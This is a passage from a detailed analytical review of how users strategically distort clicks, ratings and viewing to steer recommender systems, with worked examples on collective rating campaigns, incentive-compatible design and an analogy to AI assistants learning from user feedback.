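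Shirali also claims that clicking can enlarge the steerable set when the other users' behavior favors the tempting content. The paper's formula implies the opposite. In the 70 percent example, listeners who commit to clicking can accept the songs only one time in fourteen, compared with one in eleven without the click. When a listener reveals their type immediately, the algorithm makes only one wrong guess, so opening with the songs is less risky for it. The result about the shorter horizon does not depend on this claim.

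The platform may also have no reason to offer the button, because each listener who steers with it moves from content that brings 10 tracks to content that brings 5. In this model the user gains and the platform loses, unlike in the film example, where a better feed benefited both.

### A type that acts as one player

Shirali describes the players as individual users, but the equilibrium condition treats each type as a single player. When working listeners consider refusing the songs, the calculation assumes that the algorithm already predicts they will refuse.

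A single listener who refuses songs could not count on the algorithm to infer that they are at work. If every other working listener accepts the songs, the algorithm has no past refusals to learn from, and Bayes' rule does not determine what it should conclude from one. It might infer that the person is at work, or it might treat the refusal as an accident and offer another song. The foresight an individual needs therefore depends on whether similar people already refuse songs.

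Haupt and colleagues make the opposite assumption, so a group in their model can get stuck in a bad equilibrium. Assuming that a whole type commits at once rules this out. That assumption would reasonably describe a long-established habit that many people share, but it does not explain how the habit would start.

### How a platform can miss a minority's tastes

The listeners in Shirali's model act to improve their own sessions. But many recommenders use *collaborative filtering*, which predicts one person's tastes from the ratings of others, so a user can also affect other people's recommendations. Halkidi and Koutsopoulos (2020) modeled an early version of this in *Recommender systems with selfish users*. Each user's software submits altered ratings to protect privacy, while keeping that user's recommendations close to what true ratings would have produced. This limit applies only to the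 effect of a user's own changes, so no user considers how those changes affect others. Halkidi and Koutsopoulos also consider users who cooperate to protect their privacy.

Fedorova and colleagues study cooperation for a different purpose, inspired by TikTok campaigns in which users deliberately engaged with videos by Black creators, or about books by marginalized authors, because they believed the algorithm suppressed such videos. The model shows how a platform can suppress this content unintentionally.

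The platform tries to learn every user's rating of every item, but it can observe only a few. It fills in the rest by assuming that the complete table has a low *rank*, meaning that every user's row is a combination of the same few patterns of taste. A user with ratings (1, 0, 0, 4) and another with ratings (5, 0, 0, 20) show the same pattern at different strengths. In one of the paper's examples, a table with 10 users and 10 items, the platform could observe 98 of the 100 ratings and still fill in zeros for the only items that two of the users like. There are other equally simple ways to fill in the table, but Fedorova and colleagues concentrate on the one with the most zeros because it takes the least storage.

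To make the analysis manageable, they replace this process with a *low-rank approximation*. Any table R can be written as

R = ∑ⱼ σⱼ uⱼ vⱼᵀ

Each vⱼ is a pattern of ratings across items, uⱼ gives the strength of that pattern in each user, and the *singular value* σⱼ is the pattern's overall weight. The platform keeps only the patterns with weight above a cutoff α and recommends the item with the highest rating in what remains, breaking ties in favor of the more popular item.

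Suppose ten readers like only book A, ten like only book B and four like only a niche book N. Each reader rates their favorite 1 and the others 0. The weights of the three patterns are √10, √10 and √4, or about 3.16, 3.16 and 2. If the cutoff is 2.2, the platform drops the pattern for N. It then predicts that the four N readers would rate every book 0, so it breaks the tie by recommending A or B. The model measures total user welfare as the sum of readers' true ratings of the books recommended to them, which here is 20 out of a possible 24.

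### What the group has to do

Now suppose three fans of A and three fans of B give N a rating of 0.9, although they don't care for it.

| Readers | A | B | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 fans of A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 fans of A who take part | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 7 fans of B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 fans of B who take part | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 4 fans of N | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The smallest weight rises from 2 to 2.36, which is above the cutoff. The platform keeps all three patterns, so its table matches the ratings people gave. The N readers get N, and the participants still get A or B because they rated these slightly higher. Total welfare rises to 24, and nobody gets a worse recommendation.

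Fedorova and colleagues prove that this works whenever a few conditions hold. The majority and the minority like entirely different items, and the fans of the niche item like nothing else. The false rating η must be lower than every majority user's rating of their own favorite. The cutoff must be high enough to exclude the minority's tastes to begin with, and must also satisfy

α² < min{ σ², η²p + s } − η · √n · V

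Here σ is the smallest weight among the majority's patterns, p is the number of participants, s is the sum of the squared true ratings of the niche item, and n is the number of popular items. V is the participants' highest combined rating of any one popular item. In the example, the right-hand side is 8.86 − 3.82 = 5.04, just above the squared cutoff of 4.84.

Because of the subtracted term, the guarantee can apply only to a group whose tastes are spread over several popular items. The cutoff excludes N at first, so α² is greater than s, and the formula can hold only if ηp is greater than √n · V. If all the participants have the same favorite, each rates it higher than η, so V is greater than ηp and the formula fails. If everyone who rates N highly also loves A, the platform can treat the ratings of N as part of the pattern for A.

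The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Without book B and its readers, three of A's ten fans could still raise the smallest weight to 2.23, which is just enough. In an appendix, Fedorova and colleagues obtain similar results for groups whose tastes overlap.

A campaign can also backfire if participants rate N too highly. If all 20 fans of A and B rated N at 0.95, the platform would again drop the smallest pattern, which would now contain most of the difference between the participants' ratings of N and of their own favorites. For each fan of A, it would then estimate ratings of 0.99 for N and 0.95 for A. It would recommend N to everyone, and total welfare would fall from 20 to 4. Participants would still have rated N below their favorites, so following that rule alone does not protect them.

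Fedorova and colleagues give a procedure that calculates a safe rating, or returns zero if their conditions cannot be met. It requires several facts about the platform and its users, including the cutoff and the weight of the majority's weakest pattern. The researchers show that small errors in most of these inputs do no harm, and suggest that users could make reasonable estimates from their experience of the platform. But people who organize a hashtag campaign are unlikely to know the cutoff even roughly, and they can't easily limit how many others join.

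### Who has a reason to take part

The six participants in the example get the same recommendation whether or not the campaign succeeds, and the four N readers receive the entire gain. In the model, participants lose nothing by giving a false rating, so anyone who cares even slightly about the N readers has a reason to help. Fedorova and colleagues therefore need to assume only that the participants are minimally activist.

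On a real platform, a participant may have to watch videos they don't enjoy. If this lowers each of the six participants' welfare by k, the campaign increases total welfare only when 6k is less than 4, or k is below two thirds. Even then, individuals may not take part. Any two participants are enough to keep N above the cutoff, so any four of the six could stop without changing anyone's recommendations. Someone who realizes this has no reason to continue, even if they care about the N readers, but the campaign fails if too many people stop for this reason.

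With only two participants, each one affects the outcome. A person who values the N readers' enjoyment at a tenth of their own would value the campaign's success at 0.4 and take part if that outweighed the effort. They would also have to know that exactly one other person was taking part. Real campaigns may depend more on the satisfaction of joining a protest than on this kind of calculation.

The N readers have a stronger incentive. If the rating scale allowed it, they could each rate N at 1.2 and raise the weight of their pattern to 2.4 without help from other users. This would be ordinary self-interested exaggeration, like watching every video from a favorite category to the end. They need that help only if they are already giving the strongest signal the platform can record.

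The same method could promote content that nobody has suppressed. A publisher with six fake accounts could promote a book as effectively as six sympathetic readers could, if the accounts resembled ordinary fans of A and B. Fedorova and colleagues leave the effect of bots to future work.

### Why the platform can gain from a protest

Fedorova and colleagues consider two possible aims for the platform. If it wants accurate recommendations, its payoff equals total user welfare, so it gains whenever a campaign succeeds. In the example, its payoff rises from 20 to 24. If it wants engagement, its payoff is the sum of all ratings users give, and it gains 6 × 0.9 = 5.4 from the false ratings.

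They conclude that a platform need not try to remove the incentive for such campaigns, even though the participants see them as resistance. The argument is convincing for a platform that wants accuracy. For one that wants engagement, the result follows from the definition of engagement, which counts every false rating regardless of its effect on recommendations. By this measure, the platform would gain even more from the campaign that goes too far, with its payoff rising from 24 to 43 while users' total welfare fell to 4. A platform whose users left after bad recommendations would not benefit this way.

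### The test on Goodreads

Fedorova and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation with data from Goodreads, a site where people record and rate books. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on the histories of 85,238 readers of young-adult fiction. Given a reader's earlier books and four titles from 2015, the model had to choose the two that the reader had added to their shelf. It got at least one right for 98.8 percent of the 21,310 readers in the test set. But when it had to choose between niche and popular books for readers who liked the niche ones, it usually chose the popular ones.

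The researchers then chose ten rarely recommended authors and altered the training data to simulate a campaign. The participants were 80 percent of the readers whose correct recommendations included one of the 30 most popular books. Each participant added one target book to their shelf and interacted with earlier books by one, three or seven of the target authors. The researchers trained a new model for each version of the data.

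They tested the models on readers who had shelved a target book, using popular authors' books as the wrong answers. Across the ten authors, the original model recommended the target book in 47 of 149 cases, or 32 percent. When each participant interacted with one target author, that rose to 145 cases, or 97 percent. Interacting with seven authors instead of one did not improve the result (142 cases). The models' overall accuracy fell by no more than 0.2 percent.

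This result shows that false signals from one group can change what a recommender offers another group, even when the recommender is a language model that does not use the low-rank method in the theory. It does not show that a realistic campaign would work. The researchers did not test participation below 80 percent because retraining is expensive, although they expect smaller groups to succeed.

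The improvement may also have come from the model learning to choose the ten target books for almost anyone, because each was a correct answer for a very large number of readers in the altered data. Such a model would do just as well on readers who wanted the books. The problem would hardly affect overall accuracy if the target books seldom appeared among the wrong answers, which the researchers drew at random. A better check would be to offer the target books to readers with no interest in them.

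The researchers' survey supports the assumption that some users want to influence other people's feeds. It doesn't establish how many would act in an organized group or keep engaging with content they dislike.

### Comparison with a lone user

The table compares the two models with Cen and colleagues' repeated game, in which a lone user responds to a committed platform.

| | Lone user and committed platform | Shirali | Fedorova and colleagues |
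|---|---|---|---|
| Who moves first | The platform | Users, with each type acting as one | Users, but under a fixed platform rule |
| What the platform knows | The user's clicks, which it takes as true tastes | Every type's strategy, but not the user's type | A simplified table of ratings, which it takes as true tastes |
| What users must know | The algorithm and its user models | How the algorithm responds and what other types do | Roughly, the cutoff and the population's tastes |
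| Who bears the cost | The user who distorts | Users who refuse or give in, and the platform when they steer | Participants, and the majority if the campaign goes too far |

Moving first does not by itself let users change the platform's strategy. In the model of collective action, users submit their ratings before the platform makes its recommendations, but their campaign does not change the platform's cutoff or method. The group therefore exploits a known rule, much as the lone user does. In Shirali's model, however, the algorithm chooses its best response to the users' strategies, so a credible threat can change the algorithm's behavior before anyone carries it out.

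The models also differ in what happens if the platform learns about the strategy. Shirali's working listeners benefit, because the algorithm stops offering them the singer's songs only if it can predict that they will refuse them. The campaign for book N works only while the platform treats the false ratings as sincere. If it identified the six participants and ignored their ratings of N, the N readers would go back to getting A or B. While the campaign works, the platform's records overstate the demand for N, with ratings that total 9.4 instead of the true 4.

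## Designs under which acting on true tastes is optimal

A platform that wants clicks to reflect users' true tastes can make it harder for users to distort their behavior or reduce what they gain from doing so. Cen and colleagues favor reducing the gain, because in their model users distort their behavior when a better feed is worth more to them than the effort.

This section reuses the examples with a majority and a minority, and with horror films and comedies. The figures in all the worked examples are new calculations.

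### Incentive compatibility and trustworthiness

A policy is *incentive-compatible* if no user gains by departing from their true tastes. Such a policy can still be worthless to both users and the platform. For example, Cen and colleagues imagine that YouTube recommends only videos that everyone dislikes. A myopic user ignores them all and gets a payoff of 0. A strategic user can do no better, because clicking would only lower their payoff.

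Cen and colleagues therefore call a platform *κ-trustworthy* if it meets two conditions:

1. The strategic user's limiting payoff is no higher than the myopic user's.
2. The myopic user's limiting payoff is at least κ.

The second condition resembles *individual rationality* in mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to choose the rules of a game. Individual rationality requires that people do at least as well by taking part as by staying away. A platform with a higher κ is also less likely to lose its users to a competitor.

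On the film platform, a user who likes three of the four horror films and one of the four comedies gets a payoff of 0.5 by clicking honestly and 0.75 by ignoring the comedy. The platform is therefore not trustworthy for this user at any κ. It would be trustworthy at κ = 0.5 if it disregarded clicks and showed all eight films equally often, but the user would then lose the horror feed and their payoff would fall by a third, from 0.75 to 0.5. Trustworthiness protects myopic users and the platform's data, but it can leave users who know how to steer their recommendations worse off.

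A platform can also be trustworthy for one user and not for another. A user who likes the same three horror films and no comedies gets the horror feed by clicking honestly, so the original platform is trustworthy for them at κ = 0.75. Testing a policy on users with typical tastes may therefore miss users who have a reason to distort their clicks.

### Why users have something to gain

Cen and colleagues name three sources of distortion. One is the lack of a model that fits a user's tastes. The film platform, for example, has no model for someone who likes mostly horror and an occasional comedy.

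A user may also have a mood or need that the platform cannot observe. For example, someone may want "junk" videos on some days and "healthy" ones on others. If the platform assumes that tastes are constant, this person may do better to use it for only one mood or to keep two accounts. Similarly, a shopper who usually buys everyday clothes may need something for a wedding.

The third source is an algorithm that uses accurate information in a way the user dislikes. A platform may have an exact estimate of how much someone enjoys cat videos and still fill the feed with them after a single click. Better user models would not help, because the problem is how the platform responds to the click.

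### When a well-meaning estimate rewards a false report

Statistical procedures can create a further incentive to misreport, even when they are meant only to predict what suits the user. In *The Model Selection Curse*, Eliaz and Spiegler (2018) study a platform that bases its recommendation on data about other people and one characteristic, x, that the user reports. For instance, x could be 1 if the user has visited a certain website and 0 otherwise. A visitor can report 0 by deleting a cookie.

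The platform has one noisy observation of the ideal recommendation for each value of x, written y₀ and y₁. It chooses b₀ and b₁ to minimize

∑ₓ (yₓ − b₀ − b₁x)² + c₀ · 1{b₁ ≠ 0} + c₁|b₁|

and recommends b₀ + b₁r to a user who reports r. The first term measures how badly the estimates fit the data. The second is a fixed penalty for using the characteristic at all, and the third is a penalty that grows with its estimated effect. The third penalty is the one used in *lasso*, a common form of regression that drops weak predictors. Penalties keep the platform from reading too much into a small sample.

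If c₁ is 0, the platform uses the characteristic only when the two observations differ by at least √(2c₀). Otherwise it recommends their average to everyone.

Suppose the ideal video length is 11 minutes for visitors to the website and 10 minutes for others. Each observation is one minute too low with probability 3/4 and three minutes too high with probability 1/4, so the errors average zero. With c₀ = 8, the platform uses the characteristic only if the observations differ by at least four minutes. This happens only when the observation for visitors is too high and the one for others is too low, which has probability 3/16. The platform then believes that visitors want 14 minutes and others want 9.

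A visitor who keeps the cookie gets a video three minutes too long, while one who deletes it gets a video two minutes too short. The visitor's loss is the squared error, so it is 9 if they are honest and keep the cookie, and 4 if they delete it. In all other cases, the choice makes no difference. The visitor should therefore delete the cookie, even though the platform is doing its best to help.

Eliaz and Spiegler named this effect after the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who has most overestimated the prize. Here, the user's report matters only when the platform uses the characteristic, which it tends to do when it has overestimated the characteristic's importance.

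The effect in this model requires both noise and selection. Without the penalty, the visitor's expected loss is 3 with an honest report and 4 with a false one. The range of penalties that Eliaz and Spiegler give for their version of the example is therefore too wide, because it includes penalties so small that the platform always uses the characteristic, in which case honesty is best.

They also prove that honesty is optimal if the errors are symmetric around zero. Viewing data may well violate this condition, since a viewing time can be very long but cannot be negative.

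Honesty can fail for a simpler reason if the platform has more data about one group than another. Suppose there is no penalty, and the platform has 100 observations of people who have not visited the website but still only one of a visitor. A visitor who tells the truth has an expected loss of 3, because the platform relies on that single observation. Deleting the cookie reduces the expected loss to about 1.03, because the visitor then gets a recommendation aimed at the wrong group but estimated much more precisely. A member of a small minority may thus gain by passing as one of the majority, which is the opposite of the exaggeration in the group model.

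More data reduces the problem but may not remove it. If the penalty stays the same, Eliaz and Spiegler's formula implies that the visitor should still delete the cookie even with unlimited data, as long as the true difference between the groups is below 1.14 minutes. But the benefit of deleting it becomes negligible as the sample grows. With ten observations of each group, the platform would use the characteristic only about three times in 100,000.

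In practice, analysts lower the penalty as the sample grows, but Eliaz and Spiegler left open whether they lower it quickly enough. *Non-Manipulable Machine Learning* addresses this question for lasso and argues that if a procedure rewards lying, its predictions may rest on false data. *Should Humans Lie to Machines?* (Caner and Eliaz, 2024) gives sufficient conditions for lasso to become incentive-compatible in large samples. Caner says in NC State's *New Technique Helps AI Tell When Humans Are Lying* that the method reduces the incentive to lie, but that small lies can still go undetected. *On incentive-compatible estimators* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2022) finds that selecting and shrinking predictors creates similar incentive problems when there are several predictors rather than one.

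Another approach is to pay people to report honestly. *Truthful Linear Regression* (2015), by Cummings, Ioannidis and Ligett, describes a procedure for people who might misreport their data to protect their privacy. It combines payments with *differential privacy*, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the result. As the number of people grows, the estimates approach the truth, the incentive to misreport disappears and the total payment falls to zero. This suits a survey of the whole population better than a recommender, because a recommender is meant to let each person's data affect what that person sees.

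### Anticipating strategic users

In the group model, a platform that foresees strategic behavior does at least as well on average as a naive one, because it can always copy the naive platform's policy. In the repaired example with a majority and a minority, it can raise the average payoff from 1.71 to 2.31. But to find the policy that achieves this, it has to know that minority members enjoy mainstream content. From its own data it would tend to infer the opposite, because minority members all avoid that content.

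Haupt and colleagues suggest relying more on explicit feedback, such as users' follows and requests to see less of something, to get data unaffected by strategic behavior. A platform could also survey a sample of users about their tastes, provided the answers did not affect anyone's feed.

The guarantee covers only the average payoff. The best policy may leave one group worse off than before, and it does not have to be incentive-compatible. A platform may accept some distortion if preventing it would make recommendations worse for many people.

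### Giving a minority more weight

Haupt and colleagues also consider a platform that treats a minority as larger than it is. A platform could do this by adding copies of the minority's records to its training data. They show that the minority can do at least as well as before in the cold start or in the recommendation phase. But they use a different viewing plan for each phase and do not solve for the new equilibrium.

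In the over-consumption example, the minority makes up 30 percent of users, and in equilibrium its members watch even the minority content they do not enjoy so that the platform will recognize them. The table shows the effect of counting the minority as a larger share of the population. A record is uninformative if it contains no views of majority or minority content.

| Minority counted as | Content for uninformative records | Majority payoff | Minority payoff | Average |
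|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, its true share | Majority | 2.35 | 0.91 | 1.92 |
| 52% | Mainstream | 1.69 | 1.58 | 1.66 |
| 60% | Minority | 1.02 | 2.13 | 1.36 |

When the platform counts the minority as 52 or 60 percent, everyone acts on their true tastes. The minority gains a great deal, but the majority loses more in total because it is larger and the platform now misjudges many of its members. A smaller adjustment, such as counting the minority as 45 percent, would have no effect.

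The main reason for extra weight here is therefore fairness between the groups. Ending the distortion is a minor benefit, since watching the unwanted tenth of minority content lowered each member's payoff by only 0.03.

In the repaired example, extra weight would not help. The platform already serves minority content to people with blank records. It treats anyone who has watched only mainstream content as certain to belong to the majority, so a higher estimate of the minority's size would not change how it classifies them.

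### Promising to ignore some views

A platform can also promise that views of a certain kind of content will not affect recommendations. Haupt and colleagues call this an automatic incognito mode. Users can then watch that content whenever they enjoy it, because avoiding it no longer improves their recommendations.

If the platform in the repaired example promises to ignore views of mainstream content, minority members watch all the mainstream content they like. The platform then learns that both groups enjoy this content and serves it to people with uninformative records.

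| | Majority member | Minority member | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform uses all views | 1.50 | 1.97 | 1.71 |
| Platform ignores mainstream views | 2.35 | 2.27 | 2.31 |

The result is the same as when everyone is myopic. The promise rules out the equilibrium in which the minority avoids mainstream content, so users no longer depend on luck or coordination to reach the better one. Minority members here like mainstream content as much as their own, so their extra enjoyment in the cold start does not lead to the worse recommendations later that Haupt and colleagues expect.

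Both groups watch mainstream content equally often when they are honest, so a view does not reveal a person's group. The platform therefore loses no useful information by making this promise and has no reason to break it. If the promise covered content that one group likes more than the other, keeping it would reduce accuracy somewhat, and users would have more reason to doubt that the platform would keep it.

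A naive platform would struggle to choose the right content to ignore. In the bad equilibrium, only majority members watch mainstream content, so a mainstream view looks like perfect evidence that a user belongs to the majority. The platform would conclude from its data that these views are among the last it should ignore.

Haupt and colleagues claim that such promises can never create a new equilibrium with lower welfare. Their only argument is that restricting a player's options cannot introduce new equilibria, which is wrong. In an equilibrium, no player wants to switch to another available option, so removing the options that players would have switched to can turn an unstable outcome into an equilibrium.

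The repaired example is a counterexample. If the platform starts from the truthful equilibrium and promises to ignore views of *majority* content, it can no longer recognize majority members by what they watch, and its best choice is to serve mainstream content to everyone. Users then have no reason to distort their choices, so this is an equilibrium under the promise. The majority's payoff falls from 2.35 to 2.30 and the minority's stays at 2.27, so nobody gains. Without the promise, this outcome would not be stable, because the platform would start serving majority content to anyone who had watched some.

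The loss is small here because mainstream content is a good substitute. The claim would be correct for a platform that foresaw the result of each promise and made only those that helped, which a naive platform cannot do.

### Changing what new users see

The platform also chooses which content to show during the cold start, and Haupt and colleagues identify two ways to improve this choice. Content that every group likes more makes the cold start more enjoyable, and content on which the groups differ more makes it easier to tell them apart. The two aims often conflict, since content that every group likes does little to distinguish them.

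In the repaired example, the platform could leave mainstream content out of the cold start and show equal amounts of the other two types. Minority members would then have nothing to avoid, so distortion would end. But the average payoff would be 2.18, less than the 2.31 from ignoring mainstream views, because the cold start would lack the content that both groups enjoy. Even to reach 2.18, the platform would need to know from elsewhere that mainstream content is popular, since it could not learn this without showing any.

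The campaign studied in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* gives some idea of how much a platform can learn from temporarily changing what it shows. A short-video platform promoted clips of celebrities urging people to go to bed by raising the clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen group of users. During the campaign week, this group's late-night use rose by 14.75 percent and its total use by 2.18 percent, and use stayed higher for weeks afterward.

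The researchers think this happened because the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content, so it had little data on their reactions and no basis for showing them more. The campaign supplied that data. A platform whose users avoid content they like has a similar gap in its data, and showing that content more often might help fill it. But users who avoid the content on purpose would keep avoiding it unless their incentives also changed. The campaign was meant to get people to sleep, and the experiment measured use rather than satisfaction.

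### Offering a choice of algorithms

Cen and colleagues recommend letting users choose among several algorithms each time they use the platform. They cite Twitter, which offered personalized, chronological and trending feeds. Having a choice is particularly useful when the platform cannot observe users' moods, because users can pick the feed that suits their current mood instead of training a single feed to suit them on average.

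The film platform could let users choose between a horror feed and a comedy feed whose contents did not depend on clicks. The user in the example would choose horror and get 0.75, the same as they got by ignoring the comedy. They could now click on the comedy whenever they came across it, so the platform would also get accurate data.

Cen and colleagues argue that more choice improves trustworthiness, since users can disregard an algorithm that does not suit them. More choice does improve the payoff a well-informed user can reach, but it can also create an incentive to distort. Suppose a platform starts with the feed that shows all eight films equally often, under which everyone clicks honestly. If it then adds the original personalized algorithm as an alternative, the user can switch to it and ignore the comedy, which raises their payoff from 0.5 to 0.75 but makes the platform's data less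 reliable. To avoid this, the platform has to make each algorithm incentive-compatible and keep a click in one feed from affecting the others in ways users dislike.

### Separating requests from viewing

A platform learns from what users watch, so users sometimes have to skip something they would enjoy to control what it learns. Haupt and colleagues point out that explicit feedback avoids this conflict, because a user can watch a clip and then ask for fewer like it.

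The *revelation principle* in economics is a general reason to expect this to work. If people can reach an outcome by responding strategically to a rule, a designer can usually reach the same outcome by asking about their preferences and carrying out the strategy for them. The film user would only have to ask for horror to get the horror feed, without having to ignore the comedy. A platform that learns only from viewing cannot do this, because its users can express a preference only by changing what they watch.

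If every user in the repaired example names their favorite type of content and the platform uses only these requests, majority and minority members always get their own group's content. The average payoff is 2.39, higher than under any other remedy for this example, because the platform no longer has to guess from a short viewing record.

This result depends on three assumptions that real platforms may not meet:

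- *Viewing no longer affects the feed.* If the platform combines requests with dwell time, as X does, users still have a reason to control their dwell time.
- *Everyone makes a request.* Shirali's model shows that even a small cost of pressing a button can deter impatient users. If the platform judges everyone else by their viewing, they can still gain by distorting it.
- *The platform treats a request as a request.* The music-player participant who gave a hated song a thumbs-up to get more punk gave a sensible answer to "What should we play next?" but a false answer to "Did you enjoy this?"

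A platform that needs both kinds of information could ask the two questions separately and promise not to use the second answer for recommendations. But asking directly does not solve Eliaz and Spiegler's problem, because their user also answers a direct question and may still gain from a false answer, given how the platform processes it.

### Learning more slowly

A platform can reduce what users gain from distorting their choices by waiting before it acts on new behavior. In 2022, Haghtalab and colleagues used such a delay for agents who discount the future. If each item counts d times as much as the one before, with d < 1, a delay of D items multiplies the benefit of a distorted choice by dᴰ.

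In the one-clip example, a delay of one item was enough to make a person with d = 0.9 watch the clip. At d = 0.95, the delay would have to be five items, and at d = 0.99 it would have to be 38. The more patient users are, the longer the platform has to show them recommendations based on old information.

If users care only about the long run, as Cen and colleagues assume, no delay in the platform's updates is long enough to make acting on true tastes optimal. On the film platform, the user who ignores the comedy eventually gets 0.75 instead of 0.5, whether the platform updates its beliefs after every film or once a year.

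Delay also does not change users' incentives if they do not know about it, as with TikTok users who wrongly believe their feed responds immediately.

### Controls on existing platforms

Some platforms already offer controls that resemble these remedies. Spotify lets listeners exclude music from their taste profile, the summary of their listening that it uses to make recommendations. This works like a promise by the platform to ignore some consumption, except that the listener chooses which.

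In the repaired example, suppose the platform adds an exclusion button while the minority is avoiding mainstream content. A single minority member can then watch the mainstream content they like and exclude it, which raises their payoff from 1.97 to 2.27 even if nobody else changes their behavior. Without the button, no member could escape this bad equilibrium alone.

The button does not correct the platform's estimate of the population's tastes. If every minority member uses it, the platform still receives no evidence that they like mainstream content, so it keeps serving minority content to people with blank records. The majority's payoff stays at 1.50, and the average payoff rises only to 1.84, compared with 2.31 if the platform ignores mainstream views for everyone. The benefit to each individual who uses the button would also shrink if the platform treated exclusions as further evidence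 about the user.

Answers to the TikTok survey suggest that some people would use a private mode, although the survey recorded intentions, not behavior. Some respondents did not want to lose personalization, which is a reason to let people exclude particular items instead of switching off all learning.

Instagram's topic controls are closer to explicit feedback because users can say which subjects they want more or less of without changing what they watch. These controls remove the incentive to distort viewing only to the extent that the recommender gives stated preferences more weight than viewing. Someone who asks for less celebrity news but expects each celebrity clip they finish to bring more will still avoid finishing them.

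Feed resets, which let a user start again without their old history, help people recover from mistakes. On the film platform, a user who lost the horror feed through one accidental click on a comedy could reset and get it back by ignoring comedies from the beginning, but they would still have to ignore comedies they like. Steering is still necessary with resets, but it is less risky. Resets may even encourage it, since users can erase the result of a failed strategy.

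## What the models imply for assistants that learn from interaction

The main models of strategic users describe people who use recommenders. Text-based AI assistants also learn from their users, so some of the same incentives should arise, but this is an argument by analogy. The closest evidence comes from research on people teaching robots and from bargaining experiments in which participants believed they were training an AI. None of these studies used an assistant that remembers its user. As before, figures in the worked examples are new calculations unless a source is named.

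### Learning about one user and learning from all of them

An assistant can adapt to one person by saving notes ("prefers short answers") and reading them before later conversations, or by drawing on that person's past chats. Its developer can also use conversations and ratings, such as a thumbs-up, to train the next version for everyone. Products combine these methods in different ways, and a user who wants to influence the assistant has to know which ones it uses.

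| How the assistant learns | Whom it affects | Closest model |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and past chats | The user they concern | A lone user facing a committed platform |
| Training on conversations and ratings | Everyone who uses the next version | Groups of users whose records shape the platform's rule |

When an assistant remembers a user, that person's behavior changes only the answers they get later. They may gain by distorting their behavior, but this leaves the company with misleading data if it changes how the assistant works. When a company trains the assistant on users' conversations, one conversation among millions has almost no effect, so an individual has little selfish reason to distort their behavior. Organized groups may still have a reason to do so. A habit that many people share can also change how the company interprets a request, even if none of them intended this.

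A recommender moves first by picking an item for the user to react to, whereas with an assistant the user moves first by making a request. A myopic user asks for whatever would help most now. To influence later answers, a strategic user may drop a question, reword it or adjust how they rate an answer. They can also explain why they are asking, which someone swiping past a clip cannot do.

Shirali applies the steering model to chatbots. In one example, a company charges for each call to its chatbot. Long conversations suit a student who wants to learn, but an engineer may want a quick answer. The engineer is like the listener who wants calm music at work. If long replies are worth 0.6 to the engineer and short ones are worth 1, and engineers are too few to change how the chatbot opens, an engineer gains by refusing the first long reply only when looking more than 2.5 replies ahead.

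### Teaching a machine that shares the user's goal

Robotics researchers have long treated some distortion of behavior as useful. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers what people want from what they do, assuming that they pursue their goals efficiently. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this assumption rules out teaching. For example, making coffee efficiently is a poor way to show a watching robot where the spare coffee is.

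They therefore model the situation as a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward,

R(s, a-human, a-robot; θ)

where s is the state of the world, the two a's are their actions, and θ describes the person's preferences. Only the person knows θ. Both want the largest discounted sum of rewards. The person therefore has a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, although the model does not set either as a goal.

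In their example, the person first makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples.

| The person makes | Worth | The robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
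| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

A myopic person makes two staples. A strategic person makes one of each item, giving up 0.02 to show the robot that they value the two almost equally, which adds 4.1 to the robot's output. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that a strategic person should do this whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. A myopic person makes one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5. Only people with nearly balanced tastes benefit, so the average gain over all values of θ is 0.27 on a total of 69.

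The person's lesson leads the robot to the right choice even if the robot does not expect to be taught. A robot that assumes the person is myopic takes "one of each" to mean that θ is exactly 0.5 and makes 50 of each, but it is too confident about the person's taste. A robot that expects teaching also makes 50 of each, but it infers only that θ is between 0.45 and 0.55.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a navigation task with 500 random sets of preferences. Demonstrations designed to teach gave the robot a better estimate of the preferences than demonstrations that only maximized immediate reward. The researchers concluded that designers should expect experienced users to teach. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) solves larger versions of the game. In its solutions, the person teaches,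 the robot interprets the behavior as teaching, and the person ends up better off.

Haupt and colleagues say that their recommender model, in which coordination can fail, can be framed as this kind of cooperative game with many people. The best solution to the game avoids such failures by assuming that the person and the robot settle on matching strategies in advance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call programming both sides this way clearly infeasible, and they leave open how two independent parties would arrive at matching strategies.

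An assistant's user faces this problem with every rating. Someone may give a thumbs-up to a mediocre answer because it was short. The next answers improve if the assistant learns from the rating that the user prefers short answers, but the user gets more mediocre answers if it learns that the content was good.

### Mistaking a habit for a lesson

A machine can mistake a user's teaching for ordinary behavior, or ordinary behavior for teaching. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask which mistake is worse. In their terms, a *literal* person simply pursues their goal, like a myopic user, while a *pedagogic* person acts to teach. A literal robot assumes that the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes that the person is pedagogic.

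In their example, a robot knows it may walk on the pavement and has to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show the robot that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both stay on the pavement.

Suppose the robot initially considers the two rules equally likely, and the person takes the pavement. A literal robot lowers the probability that grass is allowed from 1/2 to 1/3. A pedagogic robot lowers it to zero, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. If the person was literal, the pedagogic robot may now be certain of something false. If the person was teaching, the literal robot favors the correct rule but is less sure than it could be.

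An assistant could make the pedagogic robot's mistake when it interprets users' silence. If it assumes that users who dislike long answers will say so, it will conclude that everyone who does not complain wants long answers, even though many of them may not have bothered to complain.

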